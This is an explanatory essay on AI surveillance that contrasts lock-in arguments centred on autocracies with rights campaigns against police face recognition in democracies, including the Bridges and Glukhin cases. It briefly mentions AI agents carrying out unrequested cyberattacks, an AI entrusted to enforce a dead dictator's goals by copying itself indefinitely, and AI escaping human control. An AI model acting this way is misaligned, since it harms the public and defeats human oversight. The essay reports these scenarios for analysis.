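# AI surveillance in autocracies and democracies: lock-in arguments, rights campaigns and international agreement

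## What do the two agendas want to stop, and where?

AI surveillance is the use of machine-learning software to identify, track or categorize people from video, photographs, messages and other records. Governments of every kind use it. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein counted 97 countries with known AI surveillance tools. V-Dem, a research institute that grades political systems, classed 52 of those countries as democracies in its data for 2021.

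Two groups want to limit AI surveillance, for different reasons. Some writers on the long-term risks of AI fear that it could help an oppressive regime stay in power permanently, and those who name a likely place usually name China or another autocracy. Human-rights organisations hold every government to the same standard and direct much of their work at police forces and border agencies in democracies. Feldstein noticed a similar split in public commentary, most of which dealt either with China or with debates inside liberal democracies. Both groups see international agreement as part of the answer, so it matters whether one agreement could serve them both.

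### Cameras in the main square

In live face recognition, police cameras film people in a public place, such as a city's main square, and software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of reference images of people the police want to find. The software converts every face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and scores how similar two templates are. When a score rises above a threshold the police have chosen, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If the person is not the one on the list, the alert is a false match, or a "false alert" in the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for forces in England and Wales.

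If the police lower the threshold, they find more of the people they want but also wrongly flag more strangers. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, reports a 2023 laboratory test of the algorithm that London's Metropolitan Police use. At the police's own settings, the algorithm had an 89 percent chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, its chance of wrongly flagging anyone else was at worst 1 in 6,000.

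Suppose 60,000 people cross the square on a Saturday, and 20 of them are on a list of that size. The system would flag about 18 of those 20. At the worst-case rate, it would also flag about 10 people who are not on the list, so more than a third of the alerts would be wrong, even though each passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged is tiny.

Police report much lower error rates from street use. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that the force's cameras captured more than 3 million faces in 2025 and triggered 12 false alerts, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That is about one false alert per 250,000 faces. At that rate, the square would have one false alert every four days if every day were as busy as that Saturday. A low error rate does not guarantee a useful result. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got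 one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

Retrospective face recognition works on stored images. After a robbery, detectives can take a still from a camera or a bystander's phone and search for the suspect's face. Every police force in England and Wales does this, using a shared library of custody photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, and a trained operator decides whether any of them is a match. Police don't need to draw up a watchlist in advance, so they can search footage of a lawful demonstration for as long as someone keeps it.

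A scraped face database is one that a company builds by copying face images from the internet without consent. Unlike a custody library, which holds only people the police have photographed, it could include a shopper who has never dealt with the police but whose friend once posted a holiday picture of them. Amnesty International UK's *Call to Ban Facial Recognition Technology that amplifies racist policing* describes developers scraping millions of images from social media profiles and driver's licences. Feldstein reported that American public agencies use software from Clearview AI, a private vendor that scrapes social media.

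The system works the same way whoever writes the watchlist, and whether it lists robbers or the organisers of last month's protest. People disagree about whether the square is under mass surveillance. Broadly defined, mass surveillance means monitoring a population or crowd without individual suspicion of the people in it, and software that scans 60,000 faces to find 20 fits that definition. British police answer that they look only for people on the list and delete everyone else's biometric data immediately. Legal definitions vary, so anyone drafting a treaty would have to choose one.

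### What each agenda asks for

The lock-in agenda aims to prevent a harm that has not happened yet. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes a regime that demands complete subservience from its population and lasts for centuries, millennia or indefinitely. Earlier totalitarian states fell to foreign enemies, resistance at home or trouble after a leader's death, and proponents fear that advanced AI could remove all three dangers. Surveillance matters mainly because it could make resistance impossible to organise. In the autocracy-focused version of the argument, existing autocracies, above all China, are the most likely places for this to happen. 80,000 Hours proposes governing advanced AI so that dictators cannot misuse it, designing global institutions that also protect freedom, developing defensive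 technologies such as encryption, and protecting democratic institutions.

The rights agenda responds to harm that campaigners say is already happening. In an open letter published by Amnesty International (2021), more than 170 organisations wrote that face recognition had damaged privacy, free assembly and equality, and that even the idea of such cameras discourages people from exercising their rights. The human-rights test is whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and the signatories concluded that no safeguard could make this one acceptable. They called for an outright ban on governments and private companies using the technology in publicly accessible spaces, and for reparation to people it had harmed. A later appeal by 180 experts, Statewatch's *Global call to stop facial recognition surveillance*, also covered the surveillance of people in migration and asylum settings.

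The letter lists China, Russia, Myanmar and the United Arab Emirates as offenders alongside the United States, England, Slovenia and India. Individual campaigns often have much more local targets. Amnesty began its "Ban the Scan" campaign in New York City. In August 2026, eight organisations wrote to one English police force to oppose its plans for live face recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). Campaigners may also have more chance of being heard in such places. In November 2026, the British government promised an independent watchdog and new legal safeguards (Home Office, 2026, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*).

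The two agendas differ only in emphasis in their target states, meaning the states whose conduct an argument, campaign or rule is mainly meant to change. 80,000 Hours does not single out present-day China, and one route to permanent tyranny it describes is the collapse of a democracy in which somebody uses advanced AI to disempower rivals and undermine elected institutions. On the rights side, the listed signatories of Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance* include Roskomsvoboda and Net Freedoms from Russia, Human Constanta from Belarus and Masaar from Egypt. Some of the remaining difference comes from what people mean by authoritarianism. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) distinguishes authoritarianism as a type of regime from authoritarianism as a set of practices that any government can adopt. The autocracy-focused argument is about regimes, while rights campaigners want to stop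 the practices wherever they occur.

### A violation can end

Even the gravest rights violations can be temporary. 80,000 Hours recounts that the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. Nothing could undo that for the victims, but the regime fell. In the invented city, a woman arrested after a false match can win compensation in court, and voters can elect a council that takes the cameras down. The signatories of the 2021 letter ask for reparation, so they assume that some court or government will be able to grant it.

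Lock-in means losing the ability to make such corrections because a political order has become so entrenched that it cannot be changed for a very long time, perhaps forever. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the span at centuries, millennia or longer. However, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that rulers might be able to change their society but never do so, and that this is one of the central cases people have in mind when they talk about lock-in.

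*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) avoids the problem by defining lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of society locks in at a given moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Forethought accepts this as the best definition available but concedes that it sets no clear threshold, since nobody has fixed how much uncertainty counts as "notable". An observer could therefore document a violation in the square on the day it happens, but only estimate whether the city's political future had become much less uncertain.

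Rights groups can point to arrests and to protesters under surveillance, while the case for lock-in rests on forecasts. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They say this is mostly a claim about feasibility, and they discuss likelihood only briefly. 80,000 Hours estimates probabilities for roughly the next century: a 25 percent chance that entrenchment becomes technically possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 percent. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the inputs are guesses, and doubling each one would make the result eight times as large. These writers take even a small probability seriously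 because the loss, if it really were permanent, could matter a great deal.

Lock-in can also happen without surveillance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and lie detection as one mechanism of lock-in, alongside AI systems whose values never change and commitments that bind indefinitely. Forethought also imagines a dictatorship whose citizens, most of them AI systems, are loyal by design, so the ruler has no need to watch them. A ban on face recognition would not prevent that. Not every lasting order is bad, either. Finnveden and colleagues think that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

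In the 2021 letter, rights campaigners also warn against letting a dangerous surveillance infrastructure become permanent, and call the technology an "existential threat" to human rights. This fear overlaps with the fear of lock-in, because cameras and databases can outlast the government that bought them. But it is a weaker claim than lock-in, because a government can still lose elections in a city where the cameras are permanent.

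### Red lines, and what "incompatible" could mean

Both groups use the term "red line". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched in September 2025 with the backing of Nobel laureates and former heads of state, uses it for specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. An international red line is such a prohibition agreed between states. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes bans on uses from bans on behaviours. A ban on a use, such as mass surveillance in public spaces, restricts the people who deploy a system, even if the system is capable of it. A ban on a behaviour requires developers to build systems that refuse to engage in it even when a user asks.

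Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement by a rights organisation, grounds red lines in human-rights law that already binds states, and names biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing as candidates. The Global Call puts more weight on severe and irreversible danger. It too offers mass surveillance as an example, though its organisers endorse no particular line. Their workshops on the subject converged on six areas of risk:

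- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive cyber operations
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Mass surveillance is missing from that list, which suggests that a general agreement on AI red lines could come about and leave it out.

Governments have endorsed a ban on mass surveillance in a non-binding UNESCO recommendation, but UN officials are still only calling for a general framework for AI risks. In September 2026, Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that Volker Türk had appealed to the Human Rights Council for one. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop such a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

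The two agendas do not logically contradict each other. A person can believe both that surveillance might help the Chinese government entrench itself for centuries and that British police violate rights when they scan a crowd. A contradiction appears only with an extra premise, for instance that such surveillance is acceptable when a democracy does it. Some people believe that, but the autocracy-focused argument does not need it. Whether the agendas are incompatible in practice depends mostly on what drafters could write and what governments would sign.

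The agendas would conflict at the drafting stage if no single text could express both. A rule that no state may use face recognition to monitor crowds in public places would apply whatever the form of government, so it would cover both Beijing and Nottingham. A surveillance rule that bound only autocracies would abandon the single standard that rights groups insist on. For the lock-in agenda, the universal rule is incomplete because it leaves out lie detection and AI-controlled armed forces. Drafters might add clauses on these, but that would make the text longer and more contentious.

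Finally, the agendas would be politically incompatible if no group of states would accept a text that served both. How far a treaty could serve both depends on which states join. The Global Call cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as proof that middle powers and civil society can create binding law even when the largest military powers stay out. A face-recognition treaty made the same way, among democracies, could bind many of the police forces that rights groups campaign against. It would not bind China unless China joined, so it would leave most of the problem unsolved for anyone whose main fear is a permanent Chinese autocracy.

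## Why do lock-in arguments point at China and other autocracies?

In his 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism, Stephen Clare explains how a dictatorship in any country might become permanent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that this is most likely to happen in China. He ranks four kinds of organisation that might use AI to seize or keep power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first. Others who have worked in the industry share his fear. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as writing that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first".

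### How a dictatorship might become permanent

Clare thinks that to ruin humanity's long-term future, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely.

The emergence of a totalitarian regime is the easiest step. V-Dem classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies, and in a fifth of all countries citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators. Most autocracies are not totalitarian, but the spread of democracy has stalled, and Clare expects authoritarian regimes, including some totalitarian ones, to exist for decades at least.

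No regime has come close to dominating the world. Communist governments ruled about a third of its people in the mid-1980s, though several of those governments were rivals, and the Mongols ruled about 30 percent at their peak. Clare thinks AI could give one state a military lead so large that others would give in to threats. A regime could also avoid conquest by taking over a country that is already powerful, which Clare suggests may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Clare doesn't apply this point to China, but it fits, because China's one-party state governs about a sixth of humanity and doesn't need to conquer anyone to control a substantial part of the world.

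To entrench itself, a regime would have to survive what ended earlier ones: external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession.

External competition brought down Nazi Germany, fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, all of which lost wars. A state with far better AI than its rivals might not lose. Once dominant, it could monitor the technical progress of potential challengers at home and abroad, and attack them with conventional or cyber weapons before they caught up.

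Internal resistance depends on people finding and trusting one another and making plans. Surveillance could reveal their contacts and meetings, and reliable lie detection could identify sympathisers who had not yet done anything. Dictators' own commanders have also sometimes refused orders they thought tyrannical, and autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle.

The succession problem is that regimes often soften or collapse after a leader dies or steps down. The Soviet Union broke up a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Some rulers have tried to delay the problem by living longer. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on life extension research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Clare thinks AI offers a better method. A dictator could give an AI system control of the army, the police cameras and the state's cyber weapons, and instruct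 it to pursue the same goals forever. The system could keep many copies of itself, correct errors in its code, and move to new hardware when the old wore out.

These steps need very different levels of technology. Face recognition can already help a government find protesters, but an AI that could run a country for a thousand years would need far greater abilities and would have to stay loyal to a dead ruler throughout. A large camera network is therefore good evidence that a government can weaken resistance, but not that it has solved succession. Clare also points out that new technology might help resistance movements share information, and that a dictator seeking permanent rule would have to anticipate centuries of technical and social change.

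### What the probabilities depend on

Clare's three guesses were 25 percent that entrenchment becomes possible, 25 percent that someone tries it and 5 percent that the attempt succeeds. Their exact product is 0.3125 percent, or 1 in 320, which the profile gives as about 1 in 330. Changing one input at a time shows which guess matters most:

| Change to Clare's inputs | Overall chance | Odds |
|---|---|---|
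| None | 0.31% | 1 in 320 |
| Entrenchment is certain to become possible | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| Someone is certain to try | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| An attempt has a 25% chance of success | 1.56% | 1 in 64 |
| An attempt has a 50% chance of success | 3.13% | 1 in 32 |
| An attempt has a 1% chance of success | 0.06% | 1 in 1,600 |

Raising either 25 percent figure to 100 percent would only quadruple the result, while the 5 percent figure could in principle rise twentyfold. People can therefore disagree most about the 5 percent figure, the chance that an attempt would succeed. Clare sets it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, since a permanent totalitarian superpower would be bad for everyone else. That is plausible for democracies but less obvious for other autocracies, which sometimes help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War.

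The 5 percent figure also covers only cases in which the regime gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. One of the routes Clare describes, "one country is lost", doesn't require this. In that scenario, the government of a large country entrenches itself at home with technology that it may have bought, copied or stolen. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship inside China, with the rest of the world still independent, could reasonably use a higher figure, but they would also have to accept that less of humanity's future was at stake.

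The profile's estimate has also circulated online as 1 in 30,000, about a hundred times lower. Clare's inputs cannot produce that number. Someone probably misplaced a decimal point, either in an earlier version of the profile or when reading it. The inputs multiply to 0.003125, and misreading that as a percentage gives odds of 1 in 32,000.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Clare quotes, gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Clare's estimate of 0.3 percent covers only about a century, and would rise to about 3 percent over ten centuries if the risk stayed the same. The comparison is rough, because Caplan's estimate is for a single world government, which Clare's calculation does not clearly require.

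Caplan puts the chance of lasting global totalitarianism at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 percent if it falls to one. He therefore cares more about how many governments there are than about which of them are autocratic today. A world state set up by democracies to prevent pandemics or control AI would worry him too, because a totalitarian movement could later capture it, along with any surveillance system it had.

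80,000 Hours thinks that managing catastrophic risks may require international institutions with strong enforcement powers, that the wrong people could gain control of them, and that nobody yet knows how to weigh these dangers against each other. For Caplan's reasons, a treaty in which independent states promised not to watch crowds would be fairly safe, and safer than one that created a global inspectorate with its own surveillance powers.

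### Amodei's ranking

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei considers what a government might do with AI much stronger than any that existed then. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works unsupervised for days or weeks. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would happen if a dictator owned it.

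Amodei lists four uses of AI that he thinks tend to favour autocracy:

- Swarms of fully autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen at home.
- Surveillance systems could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications.
- Propaganda could come from an AI companion that had known a person for years and could gradually change their opinions.
- A strategic adviser, or "virtual Bismarck", could plan diplomacy and war and coordinate the other three.

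Cameras in a public square need a watchlist that somebody has already drawn up. Amodei worries about an AI that could write the list. It would break into computers, study billions of conversations and work out who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. The government could then break up a group of dissidents before it had organised anything.

He thinks dictatorships today are less repressive than they could be because they need people to carry out their orders, and most people are willing to be only so cruel. If AI could carry out their orders instead, rulers would no longer depend on people's willingness.

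In ranking those who might misuse these tools, Amodei considers how much access they have to AI, how much political power they start with, and whether they have a history of repression. In order of severity, he is worried about:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. Its government is autocratic, runs a high-tech surveillance state and has already used AI surveillance in repressing the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people in the country's northwest.
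2. Democracies competitive in AI. They have laws and customs that stop the army and intelligence agencies from turning on the population. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards, some of which are already eroding.
3. Other non-democracies with large datacenters. Most cannot build leading AI systems themselves, but they could seize datacenters on their territory and use the AI running there.
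4. AI companies. They have the computers, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, though they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei worries most about China because it combines a repressive government with advanced AI. He gives much less weight to North Korea, which is among the most repressive states but has no significant AI industry. He also ranks China above the United States, which has more capable AI but a less repressive government. He says he feels no hostility towards China, and he thinks its own people are the most likely victims. In his view, AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there and in other autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology.

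Amodei considers democracies with advanced AI more dangerous than most of the world's autocracies, so a rule that exempted these democracies would leave out the second most serious threat on his list.

### What he wants governments to do

Amodei's main proposal is to stop selling chips, chip-making equipment and datacenters to China. He calls this perhaps the most important single action available. China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years, so sales now would help the Chinese government when it mattered most. In a May 2026 paper describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic similarly argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

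He also wants democracies to use AI for defence and intelligence, so that they can protect themselves, contain autocracies and weaken them from within. Anthropic supplies the American defence and intelligence agencies for this reason.

Amodei would forbid democratic governments from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. He doubts that existing American law is enough. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but he thinks it would probably allow the government to record everything people say on street corners. Until recently, nobody could have listened to that many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and assess the loyalty of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil-liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

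Once democracies had accepted these limits, he would use them as a precedent for an international taboo. He argues that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should, in some cases, count as a crime against humanity. He also raises the more radical possibility that autocracy will be an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. Finally, he recommends close scrutiny of AI companies, including his own.

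The proposals differ greatly in how they treat autocracies. A taboo on mass surveillance would apply to everyone, so a rights campaigner could support it and still hold every government to the same standard. The chip ban targets a particular government. If autocracy itself became unacceptable, there would be little point in asking the Chinese government to sign an agreement, since no promise about surveillance could make that government acceptable.

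Amodei's later essays of 2026 move some way towards a common standard. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of countries that would share chips among themselves and deny them to outsiders. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, including bans on using fully autonomous weapons domestically and on agencies buying people's data from private companies and analysing it in bulk. Democracies would join first, but other countries could follow if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. In effect, membership would depend on a country's conduct rather than its regime type, though the Chinese government would still have to give up much of its surveillance to qualify.

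He has also become more willing to work with Beijing. In January he was sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI, except on biological weapons, though he also called for the taboo. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on slowing AI development, as far as they could verify compliance. He changed his mind about the pace because progress had sped up as AI helped to build its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated the aim as coordinating with China on AI safety while keeping export controls. Amodei still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

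### Which premises are about autocracy?

Much of the argument that AI could enable lock-in applies to any government. Soldiers and officials who refuse unlawful orders protect people in democracies too, and machines could replace them. Software that infers disloyalty from private messages would work as well for the US government as for China's. Any country that led in AI might extend its lead, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. An AI system could also keep enforcing a leader's wishes after the leader's death, whether that leader had been elected or had taken power in a revolution.

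The premises specific to autocracy are mostly about the starting position. An elected leader who wanted to rule forever would first have to overcome elections, courts and a legislature. The Chinese Communist Party faces no competitive national elections and already has a surveillance system, so it only has to prevent change. Chinese citizens have no say in how it uses AI and could not vote for a government that would switch the system off. This is the best reason for focusing on autocracies before democracies, though its strength depends on how well democratic checks work in practice.

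By Amodei's criteria, China is more dangerous than other autocracies because of its AI industry, and it would become less dangerous if Chinese companies fell far behind. An American government no longer constrained by courts and elections would be more dangerous than China's, because it would have both unchecked power and the most advanced AI. The argument for focusing on autocracies therefore depends on a judgement about which government is currently closest to having both, and its proponents should be ready to revise it if that changes.

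### Autocratic or aggressive?

Critics of Amodei reply that a government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else's. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to the January essay in the American political magazine Current Affairs, argues that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country, and that the danger of a country having AI weapons should be judged by whether it is aggressive. The article rates the United States as much worse than China by that test, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 11 September 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. The newsletter Nonzero makes a similar point about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was illegal because Ukraine is a sovereign state, regardless of whether it is a democracy.

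The distinction is sound, and it exposes a gap in the case for chip controls. Amodei moves quickly from the Chinese government's repression at home to the danger that it will dominate other countries, but repression at home doesn't establish that danger. China's past behaviour is also a limited guide to how it would use the overwhelming military advantage that worries Amodei, because it has never had one. Nor does Current Affairs discuss Taiwan, which Amodei names among the democracies that need defending.

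In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how a lead in AI would turn into military domination. He quotes Amodei's warning in the September essay that with such a lead China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he argues that building a drone fleet also takes minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines, and that one country could lead in software while another led in manufacturing. He also finds it inconsistent that Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, yet assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. The September essay partly anticipates this objection, since Amodei writes in the passage Bauschard quotes that Chinese projects would run that risk themselves. The problem is more serious for Clare's immortal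 dictatorship, which needs an AI that never stops obeying.

Both critics also fear that trying to stay ahead of China would provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent. Current Affairs describes this as a security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, its rival sees preparations for an attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. It compares Amodei's proposed alliance of democracies to the rival blocs that turned a local crisis into the First World War. Beijing could also see a growing American lead as its last chance to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

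The reaction to the September essay suggests that Chinese officials see such proposals as hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang as saying that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Amodei does have a commercial interest in restricting his competitors' access to chips, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but doesn't make them false. Chinese officials also have an interest in getting the chips.

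Amodei's January essay already contained an answer to the objection that autocracies aren't necessarily aggressive. Lock-in could happen without any country invading another. If several powers had advanced AI and none could conquer the others, the world might divide into separate spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government repressing its own population. People in those spheres would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with, so they might never be able to overthrow their rulers.

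Current Affairs concedes that it would be disturbing if AI entrenched the Chinese government's power over its people, but asks why the United States should fear this. From a human-rights point of view, the repression of Chinese citizens matters whether or not it threatens Americans, and on this point rights campaigners are closer to Amodei than to his critics.

This answer supports some of Amodei's remedies better than others. Chip controls might slow the building of an AI surveillance state. A stronger American military might deter an invasion, but it would do little for a dissident in a Chinese city if neither side could defeat the other. People inside a sphere would need limits on what their own government could do to them, just as much if the sphere had once been a democracy. The international taboo fits that need best, but it would help people in China only if their government came to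 respect it, and Amodei wants to deny that same government chips.

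## Why do rights campaigns oppose police face recognition in democracies?

Campaigners against police face recognition rely on human-rights law, which limits what governments may do to their own populations. In Britain the main source of this law is the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that also binds most other European states. Article 8 protects private life, and Articles 10 and 11 protect free expression and peaceful assembly. A government may interfere with these rights if it can justify doing so, and most of the legal argument about police cameras is over what counts as a justification.

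### Six questions about a van

In November 2026, Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced plans to use live face recognition for the first time, in the city of Bath. Officers would bring cameras in marked vehicles, put signs around the area and compare passers-by with a watchlist drawn up for that deployment. A senior officer would authorise each operation, and the force would delete the watchlist afterwards. A court that tested such an operation against human-rights and equality law would need answers to these questions:

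1. Do the police have a legal basis? They need published rules, clear enough for people to foresee who might be on the watchlist and where the van might go.
2. Do they have a legitimate aim? The Convention lists acceptable ones, including public safety and the prevention of crime. Finding a man wanted for rape clearly qualifies, and identifying the mayor's critics does not.
3. Is the scan necessary? It has to be capable of helping, and the police must not have a less intrusive method that would work as well. If they know the man's address, they can knock on his door.
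4. Is it proportionate? The likely benefit has to justify the harm. The police could more easily justify scanning a crowd to find a murderer than scanning the same crowd to find people with unpaid fines.
5. Does it discriminate? The software might wrongly flag Black people more often than white people, or the police might send the van mostly to neighbourhoods where ethnic minorities live.
6. Is there a remedy? Anyone the police stop by mistake needs a way to find out why, to complain and to get compensation.

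A police face recognition operation without a proper legal basis is unlawful, even if it catches many criminals. European judges usually consider necessity and proportionality together, asking whether an interference with a right was "necessary in a democratic society".

None of the six answers depends on how the government came to power. The Convention restricts interference by any "public authority", which includes the police in London as well as in Moscow. The word "democratic" refers to the standard that judges apply to every member state, based on what they decide a democratic society would need. If a party won an election after promising more cameras, its mandate wouldn't show that officers had a good reason to put a particular person on a list. Somebody who looks like a wanted man could be stopped every week, even though the voters who approved the cameras may never notice them.

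Democracy can still help a government pass the test, because democracies are more likely to have published rules, accurate records and independent courts. But even under an elected government, the police have to show that these safeguards exist and cover the van.

### A shopping street in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the first test case on live face recognition by British police. On 21 December 2017 he was in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, where South Wales Police had parked a van with cameras. The force's watchlists covered 919 people, 536 of whom were suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in its area. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers arrested two people. Bridges said he had no warning until he was close to the van. Three months later he was near the force's cameras again, at a defence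 exhibition that had attracted protests in earlier years. The police made no arrests there, but they identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the previous year's event.

Bridges was not on any of the lists, and the software deleted his data almost immediately. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty and lost in 2019. The Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of its five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

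The most important issue was legal basis. The judges held that face recognition needed clearer rules than the force had, because it was a new technology that automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of people, most of whom were of no interest to the police. They rejected the police's comparison with ordinary photography and CCTV, which need little specific law. The force's policies did not make clear who could be put on a watchlist, since one category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could cover almost anyone. The policies also did not limit where the force could use the cameras. The force had only described where it had already used them, including concerts, sports events and indoor arenas.

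Bridges also won on equality. British public bodies must consider whether their policies might discriminate, and the force broke the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The Court of Appeal noted that it had no clear evidence of actual bias. The force's written assessment of the risks to people's data was also inadequate, because it was based on the wrong assumption that the scanning did not infringe anyone's right to private life.

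However, Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. His lawyer argued that they should also count the effect on everyone else at the two sites while the cameras were running. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible, and that the balance was not "a question of simple multiplication".

This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that scanning a crowd is wrong because of the number of people in it. But the judges had already found the scanning unlawful, so their view on this point did not decide the appeal. They also accepted that a challenge to a general policy, rather than to two particular deployments, might require a court to consider everyone affected. And some of the harm that campaigners describe isn't the sum of many small intrusions. If the cameras keep 500 people away from a march, the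 march is smaller even though the police scanned none of those people.

South Wales Police did not appeal the ruling. The court had identified what was missing from their policies, but it did not prevent them from using the cameras again under better rules.

### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

Three years later, the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the Convention, considered a much harsher use of the technology. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram. The pictures did not name him, but officers identified him within two days. A week after the protest, they arrested him at a metro station. According to Glukhin, they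 told him that the metro's face-recognition cameras had identified him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. Russians may demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether the police had used face recognition at all, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Court concluded that they had, since nothing else explained how quickly officers had identified Glukhin, and the Russian government did not deny it when the Court asked. The government also cited a decree requiring metro cameras that could identify people.

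The judges accepted that the police had some legal basis, but strongly doubted it was good enough. Russian law allowed officials to process biometric data in connection with "the administration of justice", without limiting the offences or people this covered, and the government could not point to any system of authorisation or supervision. The judges assumed in Russia's favour that the aim was to prevent crime.

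Russia lost because the judges found no "pressing social need" to track Glukhin down with face recognition. They considered the technology particularly intrusive and required the highest level of justification for live use. Glukhin had not blocked traffic, damaged anything or hurt anyone. The police had also processed information about his political opinions, which the Convention protects especially strongly. The judges thought that using face recognition this way could discourage other people from protesting. They unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and free expression.

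The Court ordered Russia to pay Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. But Russia had stopped communicating with the Court about the case in March 2022 and left the Convention that September, so he had little prospect of collecting the money.

The judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* deliberately left open whether police face recognition could ever be justified. Cocito (2024) reads the ruling as forbidding the blanket use of face recognition to identify protesters unless detailed rules and safeguards are in place. A democracy might meet that condition, so campaigners who want a total ban cannot rely on this ruling alone.

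Much of the law the Court applied to Russia came from cases Britain had lost. In *S. and Marper*, it had ruled against Britain for keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. *Catt* concerned British police records of a man's attendance at protests. In *Gaughran*, the Court held that storing a person's police photograph interfered with their private life when officers could run face recognition on it.

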